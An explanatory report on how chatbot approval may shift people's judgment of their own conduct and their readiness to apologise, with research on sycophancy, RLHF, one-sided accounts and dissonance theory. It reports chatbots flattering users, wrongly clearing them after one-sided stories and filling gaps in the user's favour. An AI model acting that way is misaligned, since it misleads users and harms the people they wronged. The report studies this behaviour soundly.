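# How conversational AI affects people's judgment of their own conduct and their willingness to repair harm

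## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Chatbots are computer programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. People use them for work and to look things up, but also to discuss private matters, such as a row with a partner or whether they treated someone badly. The replies often take the user's side. Since 2025 several research groups have run experiments to test whether being told by a chatbot that they were right makes people think better of what they did and less likely to apologise or put things right.

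Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey, found that 27% of American adult internet users had used AI in the previous six months for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose, which could include amusing themselves. Of these users, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven of all adult internet users. One respondent described telling a chatbot about a relationship and asking "what did I do wrong?" In Britain, a poll of 2,000 adults released in October 2026 found that 21% use chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of Generation Z adults, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Company records give figures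 that look smaller because they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a large sample of conversations sought personal guidance and that 12% of those concerned relationships, so fewer than one conversation in a hundred sought guidance about a relationship.

### A friend's secret, and four things that could change

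In an invented case, Tom tells his friend Maya in confidence that he has lost his job. Maya tells a mutual friend. Tom finds out and stops answering her messages. That evening Maya describes what happened to a chatbot and asks whether she did something wrong. The chatbot replies that she meant well, that people naturally talk about friends they worry about, and that she did nothing wrong.

This reply could most directly change Maya's judgment of what she did. Researchers usually measure that judgment by asking people to rate how right or wrong their conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7. This report will mostly call such a rating moral self-assessment. The reply could also change how Maya judges herself as a person, that is, whether she thinks she is a loyal friend. It could change her repair intention, meaning her stated willingness to apologise, make amends or behave differently in future.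 Finally, it could change whether she actually repairs the harm, which here means whether Tom ever gets the apology.

A change in one of these may not lead to a change in the next. Maya may decide that she was wrong to tell and still think she is a loyal friend who made one mistake, because her view of herself rests on years of evidence and one evening's conversation adds little to it. For that reason, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked participants how they compared with the average person and with particular people in their lives, separately from who was to blame in a conflict.

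Judging an act to be wrong and wanting to repair the harm are only loosely linked. People apologise for things they consider justified because they want the friend back. They also keep silent about things they know were wrong, out of shame or because they expect the apology to be rejected. The intention to repair also has several parts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Maya could easily give up on apologising while resolving never to repeat a secret again.

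Ordinary obstacles can keep people from doing what they intend. Maya has to find a moment and the nerve to call, and Tom has to answer. If a trial finds that people in Maya's position rate their act 5 instead of 4, we still don't know whether they would contact Tom. Cheng and colleagues went beyond ratings by having participants write a message to the other person and counting how many admitted fault. Writing a message is closer to conduct than giving a rating, but when the quarrel was imagined, nobody could receive the message.

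Nearly any of these changes might be gone by the following week. An effect's durability is how much of it remains after a stated delay. The chatbot's approval might also affect conduct that Maya never mentioned to it, which is called spillover. For example, she might become more careless with another friend's confidences.

### Sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of its user more than the facts warrant. Early tests checked whether chatbots agreed with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. But a chatbot can also approve of what a user did while disagreeing with what the user said. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". Because the answer contradicts the user's statement, a test that counts agreement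 with statements would miss its approval of the user. Maya's case involves this approval of conduct, and whether she deserved it can't be looked up the way a capital city can.

Still, judging that approval is "more than the facts warrant" requires a standard. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reserve the term for inappropriate agreement, because a chatbot should agree when the user is right. If Maya had told the mutual friend because Tom had hinted at harming himself and she needed help, approval would be the correct answer. But the chatbot has only Maya's account, and Anthropic points out that a confident verdict on a one-sided story is risky even when it happens to be true. To measure how often chatbots approve wrongly, Cheng and colleagues used stories from an internet forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong,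 and took that vote as the standard.

Ibrahim and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts any active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the user deserves it. An affirming chatbot of this kind is instructed to treat the user's action or view as right, so it affirms every participant, including those who behaved well. If participants rate themselves as more moral after talking to it, that is evidence of influence. Whether it is also evidence of error depends on what the participants had done, which the experimenters often cannot know.

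Warmth can also be confused with sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a widely used test of sycophancy in personal advice, counts a reply as more sycophantic if it acknowledges the user's feelings, hedges its advice or accepts the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that this penalises kindness. Its deliberately cold replies scored well on all three counts, but most failed a separate check for appropriate acknowledgement of the user. An AI can tell Maya that losing Tom's trust must hurt and still say frankly that she should have kept quiet.

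Chatbots lean towards approval partly because training on people's ratings can amplify a mild preference for it. Developers have people choose between pairs of replies, fit a score to the choices, and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more frequent. Suppose that raters who read Maya's question prefer an approving reply to a critical one 60% of the time. The approving reply then earns a slightly higher score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a mathematical account in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With a common way of fitting scores to choices, a 60–40 preference multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5 when β is 1, and by about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power) when β is 5. A model that began by approving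 half the time would end up approving 60% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 5.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably strengthened the shift towards agreeable replies.

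Ratings are unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined cases in which a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, the more validating reply won votes on a public website by a margin of 23 percentage points, but the margin was slightly negative in a dataset from annotators across five countries. *ELEPHANT* examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation in the replies that raters preferred, but no greater acceptance of the user's framing. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through every stage of training. Before preference training, the models had already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they had after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Some of the earlier training material came from larger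 commercial models that had themselves learned from ratings, so ratings may still have had an indirect effect. The mechanism by which ratings encourage sycophancy is sound, but how much it contributes remains unsettled.

### Reading the result of a trial

Trials test the effect of a chatbot's approval by assigning people to groups at random. Comparing people who already use agreeable chatbots with people who don't isn't enough, because those who seek one out may have been surer of themselves from the start. A trial might take 400 people, each with a story like Maya's, and assign 100 each to an affirming chatbot, a challenging chatbot that questions what they did or calls it wrong, a neutral chatbot that offers several perspectives and neither approves nor disapproves, and no chatbot. Because people are assigned regardless of how self-assured they are, the groups should start out roughly alike,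 and a later gap between them should come from the treatment or from luck. The comparison condition is whatever people get instead of the affirming chatbot.

Afterwards everyone rates from 1 to 7 how right their act was. Suppose the affirming group averages 4.6 and the challenging group 3.4. Whether that gap of 1.2 points is large depends on how much individual ratings vary. Cohen's d divides the gap between the averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's rating is from the average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, d is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a large effect, the two groups' ratings overlap considerably. When d is 0.8, a person picked at random from the affirming group would give a higher rating than a person picked at random from the challenging group about 71% of the time.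 When d is 0.2 the figure is 56%, and if the groups did not differ it would be 50%.

Chance can also produce a gap between groups, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far the observed gap could plausibly be from the true one. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval extends about 0.4 points either side of the observed gap, so a gap of 1.2 has an interval from 0.8 to 1.6. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as big as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A result above that threshold is weak evidence of no effect, especially in a small trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, a trial needs about 400 people in each group.

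Running more tests also makes it more likely that a result will cross the threshold by chance. Suppose the researchers measure all four outcomes in Maya's case and approval affects none of them. If the four measures are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is about 19%. A researcher who reports only that one will appear to have found an effect. In a preregistered trial, the researchers publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so readers can tell which results were predicted in advance.

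### Harmful compared with what?

Even with these precautions, researchers still have to choose a comparison condition, and their choice can change the conclusion. Here are the averages for the rest of the imaginary trial. Every row has the same affirming chatbot and the same ratings from the 100 people who talked to it.

| Comparison condition | Average rating there | Gap from the affirming group's 4.6 | Cohen's d |
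|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging chatbot | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| No chatbot | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Neutral chatbot | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

A newspaper could report that chatbot flattery strongly distorts moral judgment if it had only the top row, or that flattery has almost no effect if it had only the bottom row. The group with no chatbot helps explain the difference. Its average rating was 4.3, so the affirming chatbot raised ratings by 0.3 and the challenging one lowered them by 0.9. Three quarters of the gap in the top row therefore comes from criticism, which a trial without the no-chatbot group could not have shown.

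The other comparisons also have problems. People in the no-chatbot group receive no approval, but they also haven't spent ten minutes putting the story into words. With a neutral chatbot, people may read the replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval, reported that people often took supposedly neutral replies this way. If Maya reads an even-handed answer as permission, the neutral group's ratings also rise, and the gap shrinks even though approval has affected both groups. Ibrahim and colleagues chose a neutral chatbot as their main comparison to isolate affirmation from the effects of being challenged, which is a good reason but doesn't remove this problem.

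The row that applies to Maya depends on what she would have done without the affirming chatbot. Researchers cannot learn this from transcripts. Anthropic found that 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned other sources of support, but could not tell whom they would have asked instead of the chatbot. If Maya would have phoned a blunt sister, the challenging chatbot is the closest comparison and the large effect applies. If she would have told nobody, the small effect applies.

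## How people describe the harm they have done

When a chatbot tells Maya that she did nothing wrong, it is responding to her account of what happened. People's accounts of their own bad conduct tend to differ in predictable ways from the accounts others give of it, so the chatbot's approval could mislead her even if it read her message fairly and she told no lies.

Self-serving attribution is the broader tendency to credit oneself for good outcomes and blame circumstances or other people for bad ones. A student might credit ability for passing one exam and blame noise in the hall for failing the next. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 503 estimates of this bias from 266 studies. On average, people more readily attributed good events than bad ones to causes that lay in themselves, would last and would affect other parts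 of their lives (d = 0.96, a large effect).

The bias varied between groups. It averaged 1.05 in American samples, 0.70 in other Western ones and 0.30 in Asian ones, and it was largest among children and older adults. Among people with depression it was only 0.21. A depressed person who asks a chatbot "was I wrong?" may therefore say much less in their own favour, and reassurance could make their account more accurate rather than more biased. But these averages cover good and bad events in general, including ones that harm no one else, such as failing an exam, so separate evidence is needed on how people explain harm they have done to others.

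### What offenders and victims leave out

Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked people to write about angering someone and about being angered. People generally presented their own offences as understandable but tended to describe provocations by others as arbitrary or incomprehensible. Offenders also tended to describe a single incident that was now over, while victims placed it in a longer history and wrote of continuing harm and resentment. Baumeister and colleagues suggested that this difference could explain some quarrels. Someone holds back their anger at several provocations and finally reacts to all of them, and the offender, who noticed only the last one, thinks the reaction is out of proportion.

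The accounts described different quarrels, so comparing them can't establish whose account was distorted. People asked to recall a time they angered someone may pick a more excusable incident than they would if asked to recall a time someone angered them.

In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (Stillwell and Baumeister, 1997), participants all read the same story while identifying with either the offender or the victim, then retold it in their own words. Both groups distorted the story about equally, and more than a control group did, especially by leaving out facts that didn't suit their side. Offenders emphasized mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts, and left out facts that showed how serious the harm was or how responsible they were. Victims emphasized the severity of the harm and played down anything good the offender had done. The pattern appeared in all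 three experiments, including one in which the researchers asked some participants to be as accurate as possible.

None of these participants had hurt anyone or had a reputation to protect. Imagining themselves in the role was enough to skew their accounts, so someone in Maya's position could leave out the worst facts without meaning to deceive.

People may leave out some details because they don't realise those details matter, rather than out of self-interest. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, 16 undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the claimant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute. The other eight included 68.1%, in messages that were nearly as long. The sample is tiny, but the other students probably left out more because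 they didn't realise what mattered, and people in private quarrels can do the same.

### Maya's account and Tom's

Maya might describe what happened like this:

> Tom told me he'd lost his job and he was in pieces about it. I was really worried. A few days later I was having a drink with Priya, who's known him as long as I have, and it slipped out. I know it wasn't my news to tell. But she offered straight away to ask about openings at her firm. Now he won't answer my messages. Did I do something wrong?

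Tom might describe it like this:

> I lost my job and told only Maya. I asked her to keep it quiet until I'd spoken to my parents, and she promised. Four days later Priya texted to say how sorry she was, and I had to ring my parents that night so they wouldn't hear it from someone else. Maya did the same thing last year when I was getting divorced, and I let it go. I can't tell her things any more.

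Every sentence in both accounts could be true, but Maya leaves out the promise, the parents and the divorce, while Tom leaves out Maya's worry and Priya's offer of help.

A careful reader of Maya's message would probably see a small lapse by a worried friend who has half admitted it already. That is a fair reading of what she wrote, but it leads to an unfair verdict because she left out the broken promise, the hurried call to Tom's parents and the earlier episode. As a rough illustration, if her worry and Priya's offer each count 2 points in her favour, and passing on news that wasn't hers counts 3 against, she comes out 1 point ahead. The reader has added up correctly from the facts in the message. But if the three omitted facts each count 2 points against her, she is actually 5 points behind, and the verdict is off by 6.

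The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why stopping chatbots from flattering users wouldn't be enough. A chatbot that wasn't biased towards its user would still conclude from this evidence that Maya was not at fault, unless it asked for more information or declined to judge.

People are not good at correcting for this gap by discounting the offender's account. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to guess how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, though they knew that the jurors had read both. Their average guess was 12.3 after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. They were also slightly more confident in their guesses than students who had read both sides.

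### What chatbots do with half a story

Language models often fail to allow for it too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a critique of tests for legal AI, cites an experiment in which models received requests that lacked necessary information. In 41.1% of cases, the models made an assumption and answered without saying so. *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on legal consultations, describes a case in which a client gave only short answers and the model Kimi-K2.6 filled in the missing facts in the client's favour. This is only one case, but the same mistake is the one to worry about with Maya.

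Anthropic also found sycophancy in ordinary use. It occurred in 25% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In one common form, Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Talking for longer doesn't necessarily help. Users disputed Claude's replies more often in relationship conversations than elsewhere, sometimes by adding a lot of one-sided detail, and across all topics sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back.

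Researchers can also give a chatbot both sides of one quarrel in separate conversations. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels from an internet forum, pairing each post with a version told from the other party's side. DeepSeek's chatbot cleared both parties in 43% of the pairs on its public website and in 82.3% through its programming interface. Klem and Peters count these contradictory verdicts as sycophancy, but the contradiction alone doesn't establish it. The two versions contain different evidence, so a judge who simply believed each writer might also clear them both. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, and in the mother's version she has gone out for a "much-needed" night with coworkers.

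Some of a chatbot's leaning may also depend on who is telling the story, not just on missing facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote accounts of personal conflicts in the third person, changing "I" to "the main person". The models' verdicts changed in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7–8% after trivial edits such as adding a remark about the weather. The rewriting left the events unchanged, so even a complete account might not remove this leaning.

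### Friends hear one side too

People took one-sided stories to friends and spouses long before chatbots existed, and this seems to have done some harm. *Validation of Negativity* (Lemay, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies, three of them experiments, of people who told someone close to them about a conflict with an outsider. Confidants who felt close to the person wanted to be supportive, so they endorsed the person's complaints. People who received this support judged their adversary more harshly and were less willing to forgive. They also took the support as a sign of care, which made them want to keep confiding in the same person.

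Members of the team summarised the results in The Conversation, a site where academics write about their research. Among people whose partners had taken their side, 56% reported avoiding the adversary, against 19% of the others, and 20% wanted to see the adversary "hurt and miserable", against 6%. Some of the gap may exist because partners take sides more readily in worse quarrels, though the experiments make it unlikely that this explains all of it. A bigger difficulty in applying the research to Maya is that it measured how people judged and forgave someone else, whereas she has to judge herself and Tom is the one who might forgive her.

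A chatbot's approval could be more or less misleading than a friend's. Maya's friends may know Tom, remember what happened during his divorce, and hear the rest of the story when they next see him. Maya also knows that her friends are on her side and can discount what they say. A chatbot has no obvious loyalty to her, so she may take its agreement for an outside opinion. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young American adults cope with their emotions, used it that way before confronting someone, saying "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident". He would even suggest that the other person ask the chatbot. However, a developer can instruct a chatbot to ask about the absent person every time, which would soon cause arguments if a husband did it.

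Telling a story may change the teller's own view of it, whoever is listening. McGregor and Holmes (1999), in *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, had 58 students read about a couple's quarrel in which both partners were about equally to blame, then write a deliberately biased account as the lawyer for one partner, Kim, or the other, Jim. Two weeks later, the students gave their own opinions of who was at fault, from 0 (all Jim) to 15 (all Kim). Those who had defended Kim blamed Kim less, with an average of 7.6, than those who had defended Jim, who averaged 8.7, even though the students hadn't chosen their side and knew their accounts were slanted. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, found that writing a slanted letter about a character also affected what people later remembered of the original story.

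So Maya's view of what she did could change while she is still typing, and people in a group without a chatbot would not go through that change unless they also wrote down their stories.

### What this explanation predicts

The more important the facts a user leaves out, the more mistaken an AI's approval of their conduct is, but the approval may not change the user's mind any more. Someone who has left out everything awkward may already rate their conduct 6 out of 7, so approval can't raise that rating much. Approval might have a larger effect on someone who has told nearly the whole story and feels bad about what they did.

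The explanation also implies that asking people to consider the missing side should weaken the effect. The experiments on legal disputes support this, at least for people judging someone else's quarrel. In another group of 149 students, Brenner and colleagues asked half to say, before guessing the jurors' votes, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Among students who were not asked, guesses differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side they had read, compared with 2.7 votes among those who were asked.

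But the missing arguments in those disputes contained no new facts, and a thoughtful reader could have guessed most of them. Nobody could tell from Maya's message that she had made a promise, so she would have to mention it herself, and people don't always cooperate. When McGregor and Holmes asked 19 students to write, as if they were the other person's lawyer, about a real incident that had hurt them, six refused. Offenders might be more willing than people who feel wronged, but that is a guess.

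The wording of the prompt probably matters as well. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave two chatbots 2,400 requests for advice about romantic relationships and followed each reply with "Are you sure?". The second replies accepted the user's premises more often than the first. Automated scores of this acceptance often differed from human scores, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, a general challenge contains no information about the absent partner, and there is little reason to expect it to have the same effect as asking what that partner would say.

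No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either prediction directly. The closest evidence is an exploratory finding by Cheng and colleagues that an affirming chatbot mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. This fits the explanation, but instructing a chatbot to approve of the user also changes much else in its replies.

A proper test would randomly assign people to an affirming or a neutral chatbot and ask half of each group to write down beforehand what the other person would say. Suppose that, among people who don't do this writing, those with the affirming chatbot rate their own conduct 0.6 points higher than those with the neutral one. If the difference is only 0.2 points among people who do the writing, then much of approval's effect depends on the other person's side being left out. If the writing lowers everyone's ratings but the difference stays at 0.6,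 it has made people harder on themselves, and approval must work in some other way.

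## Cognitive dissonance and the discomfort that prompts amends

Approval may also affect people through their feelings. Maya thinks of herself as a loyal friend, yet she knows she gave away Tom's secret. These two thoughts conflict, and holding both is unpleasant. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance, after a theory that the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, the discomfort pushes people to resolve the conflict. A chatbot could affect how they do so.

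### Three ways to feel better

Maya can't undo what she did, but she can reduce the discomfort by repairing the harm, for example by apologising to Tom as a loyal friend would. She can also reinterpret what she did, deciding that talking to Priya was a way of looking after Tom and so wasn't disloyal. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of a meat-eater with qualms about animals who persuades himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm them. Finally, Maya can think about other ways in which she is decent, such as how she treats her family, so that one lapse matters less.

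Apologising is probably the hardest of these. Tom may not answer Maya, or he may tell her what he thinks of her. As Leunissen (2021) notes, hurting someone can threaten a person's view of themselves as moral, competent or kind, and an apology means admitting the offence aloud. Reinterpreting what happened is easier, but Maya has to believe the new interpretation, and she may suspect that an excuse she thought up herself is self-serving. A chatbot can give her an excuse in seconds, probably better worded than her own, and it appears to have no stake in the quarrel.

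In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) proposed that the amount of dissonance depends on D / (D + C). For any one thought, D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with it and C is the total weight of those that fit it. If the thoughts that conflict with Maya's thought "I told Priya", such as "I am loyal" and "the news was private", weigh 6 in total, and those that fit it, such as "I was worried", weigh 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If the chatbot adds fitting reasons that weigh 4, the ratio falls to 6/12, or 0.5. An apology might have lowered it as much, but Maya now has less discomfort to prompt one. These weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them in a real person.

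Dissonance theory doesn't specify how a person will reduce the discomfort, so it can explain Maya's behaviour whether she apologises or excuses herself. Predicting that approval reduces apologies also requires assuming that people tend to choose the easiest way to reduce discomfort. That assumption is plausible, but evidence that dissonance exists doesn't support it.

### A dollar for a lie

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend an hour on two deliberately dull tasks, loading spools onto a tray and giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a woman who was actually working for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what each student had been offered asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

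Students who hadn't lied gave an average rating of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. The $1 and $20 groups differed by a Cohen's d of about 0.7, but with only 20 students in each group, the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3.

Festinger and Carlsmith argued that the better-paid students could tell themselves they had lied for the money. The others had no such excuse, so they came to believe that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

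The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot could relieve Maya's discomfort without changing her opinion of what she did. If it tells her that she was right to talk to Priya, it offers a justification, and her rating of her own conduct should rise. If it tells her that she was exhausted and worried and that anyone might have slipped, it offers an excuse, which works more like the $20. She might still rate the act 3 out of 7 and yet not call Tom. A trial that measured only how right people thought they were would miss this effect.

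On the way to the interview, the experimenter also told every student that most people found the tasks quite interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith included this remark to help students who wanted to persuade themselves that they had enjoyed the tasks. Because all three groups heard it, the experiment can't show how much difference it made, but under their theory it should have helped most those students who had a lie to explain. An affirming chatbot offers much the same help, so its approval should also have the largest effect on people who are uneasy about what they did.

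The experiment is of little use for estimating how many people would rather repair the harm, because Festinger and Carlsmith left 11 students out of their analysis. These included two who told the woman the truth, three who refused the job, and one who chose to make amends by demanding her phone number so that he could call her and explain.

### The same idea in 39 laboratories

Later researchers usually varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that the students were free to refuse or told them to do it. Students who felt free to refuse would have no outside excuse for writing the essay, so they should change their opinion more.

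*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was a preregistered study of 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, two of the three groups argued for higher tuition fees at their own university, and the third suggested other topics for the university to look into. The averages below are for the about 3,800 students who remained after exclusions.

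| What students did | Support for the policy (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued against their own view, free to refuse | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.13 |
| Argued against their own view, told to do it | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| Wrote on other topics, free to refuse | 2.14 | 1.89 | 1.87 |

Contrary to the prediction, students who were free to refuse supported the policy no more than those who weren't (d = −0.03). The confidence interval, from −0.10 to 0.04, rules out an effect of any practical size. But arguing against their own view did make students a little more favourable to the policy than writing about something else (d = 0.26), and it made them feel more conflicted (d = 0.58). Their opinion changed by less than half a point on a nine-point scale, and on average they still firmly opposed the policy.

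The discomfort didn't seem to cause the change of opinion. Among students who had freely argued against their own view, those who reported more discomfort supported the policy less, the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts. One possible reason is that the researchers asked about discomfort last. By then, students who had changed their minds may have felt better and remembered the essay as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues also caution that they hadn't designed the study to test the role of feelings.

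The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. That would also explain why the students in McGregor and Holmes's study still leaned towards the side they had argued two weeks after writing as its lawyer. This explanation requires no discomfort, and it could apply to Maya as she types her defence or reads the chatbot's.

Defenders of the theory object that the comparison was flawed. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, argue that the students who were told to write the essay still felt fairly free to decline, rating their freedom at 4.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 9. If these students felt responsible for what they wrote, they would have felt dissonance too, and the two groups should have had similar results. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found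 that, among students who argued against their own view, those who felt they had more choice tended to change their opinions more.

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply by members of the replication team, identifies nine earlier studies that counted as support for the theory although their "low-choice" groups had felt even freer. It also points out that students with strong opinions might both feel less free to argue the other side and be less likely to change their minds, which would produce the pattern in the reanalysis without any dissonance.

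Their survey of 104 earlier experiments of this type is more damaging. The median experiment had 13.5 people per group, and none was preregistered. Reliably detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43) takes about 86 people per group, which none of the experiments had. The Harmon-Joneses note that the 1983 article the replication was based on contained two experiments, and only one found the change of opinion. They offer this as a reason against choosing that study, but it also suggests that the effect was never very dependable.

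The dispute about choice matters less for Maya, because nobody told her to talk to Priya. The comparison between students who argued against their own view and those who wrote about something else is more relevant to her case. It supports the idea that acting against one's views is uncomfortable and shifts opinion slightly, but not that the discomfort causes the shift. Any claim that chatbots change moral judgment by relieving dissonance depends on discomfort having that effect. Discomfort could still change opinions about more serious matters, since betraying a friend's confidence presumably feels worse than writing three short paragraphs about tuition fees.

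### When reassurance leads to fuller apologies

In two experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Karina Schumann found that people who had hurt someone apologised more when they were made to feel better about themselves. This suggests that people don't apologise only to relieve their discomfort, because if they did, feeling better should make them apologise less.

Schumann counts eight elements in a full apology. If Maya used them all, she would express remorse, accept responsibility, admit that she did wrong, acknowledge how it hurt Tom, explain how it happened, offer to put it right, promise to do better and ask for forgiveness. She could also defend herself by saying that Priya was bound to find out anyway, that Tom should have told his friends himself, that she'd had a drink, or that it was only one person. Schumann reasoned that people use such defences because a full apology threatens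 their sense of being a good person, and that they could admit more if they felt secure about that.

In two experiments, randomly selected participants reflected on a value important to them, an exercise known as self-affirmation, while the others did a control task. Everyone recalled an unresolved conflict in which they had hurt somebody and wrote what they would say to that person. Independent observers then counted the elements of apology and the defences in each response. In both experiments, people who had affirmed their values apologised more fully and defended themselves less. In the second, this happened whether they did the exercise before or after recalling the offence, and changes in mood didn't explain it. The timing is relevant to chatbots because they normally offer reassurance after a user has described what happened.

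The participants only wrote down what they would say, so the experiments don't show that anyone received a better apology. In contrast, *Affirming Yourself as Imagined Offender* (Smeenk, 2022), a master's thesis in which 105 people imagined having committed an offence, found that self-affirmation had no effect on their empathy, acceptance of responsibility or intention to apologise. But the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. Even if it had only two groups of equal size, the effect would have had to be about 0.55 standard deviations or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. People who have only imagined an offence also may not feel threatened by it, which would leave no threat for self-affirmation to relieve.

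Research on self-compassion, which means treating one's own failings as kindly as one would a friend's, is consistent with Schumann's work. In one of four experiments in *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (2012), Breines and Chen had students recall something they had recently done wrong. Those who then wrote to themselves about it with kindness and understanding reported more motivation to make amends and not to do it again than students who did a pleasant distracting task or an exercise to raise their self-esteem. Feeling good about themselves was therefore not enough to produce the same motivation. Writing kindly about the offence also kept the students thinking about it, which praise or distraction doesn't necessarily do.

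Vazeou-Nieuwenhuis and Schumann (2018) also linked self-compassion with willingness to apologise, but a correlation between the two doesn't show that making someone more self-compassionate would lead them to apologise. Breines and Chen's experiment is better evidence of a causal effect, although it measured the students' motivation and not what they went on to do.

### Approving of Maya or of what she did

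These findings make it important to distinguish approval of a person from approval of an act. A chatbot could approve of Maya's act like this:

> You did nothing wrong. You were worried about Tom, and you turned to someone who has known him for years. Priya may even be able to help him find a job. With some time, he'll see that you were on his side.

Or suppose that earlier in the conversation Maya had mentioned driving her father to hospital every week. The chatbot could then approve of her as a person without approving of what she did:

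> Looking after your family obviously means a lot to you, and you give up a day every week for your dad. That's still true, but you passed on something private that Tom told you, and he's hurt. What would you like to say to him?

Both replies are kind and might make Maya feel better. If dissonance theory is right, the first should raise her rating of her act and leave her less inclined to apologise, because it removes the conflict between being loyal and having told Priya. If Schumann is right, the second should make her more willing to apologise, and to apologise fully, because admitting the fault no longer threatens her whole view of herself. Her rating of the act should stay the same or fall.

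The second reply also states plainly that Maya hurt Tom. If she apologised after reading it, that statement might be the reason, and the remark about her father might have made no difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare this reply with one that pointed out the fault without the reassurance.

It may also matter what the chatbot praises. It might reassure Maya by telling her that she is a loyal friend, but loyalty is what she has failed to show. In *When Bad Things Happen to Good Feedback*, Blanton, Cooper and colleagues (1997) had students write an essay that went against their ideal of being compassionate. Praising their compassion made them justify the essay more, whereas praising an unrelated quality made them justify it less. A student who has just been praised for her compassion has more to explain away. The groups had only about 15 people each, according to a list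 compiled by Sleegers and colleagues, so the study is only a reason to be cautious about such praise.

Chatbots often mix the two forms of approval, for example by telling a user that she is a caring friend and that she did nothing wrong. A trial of such a chatbot measures the combined effect of both forms on repair. A small average effect could therefore mean that neither form matters much, or that they have opposite effects that cancel out.

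### Guilt as a reason to repair

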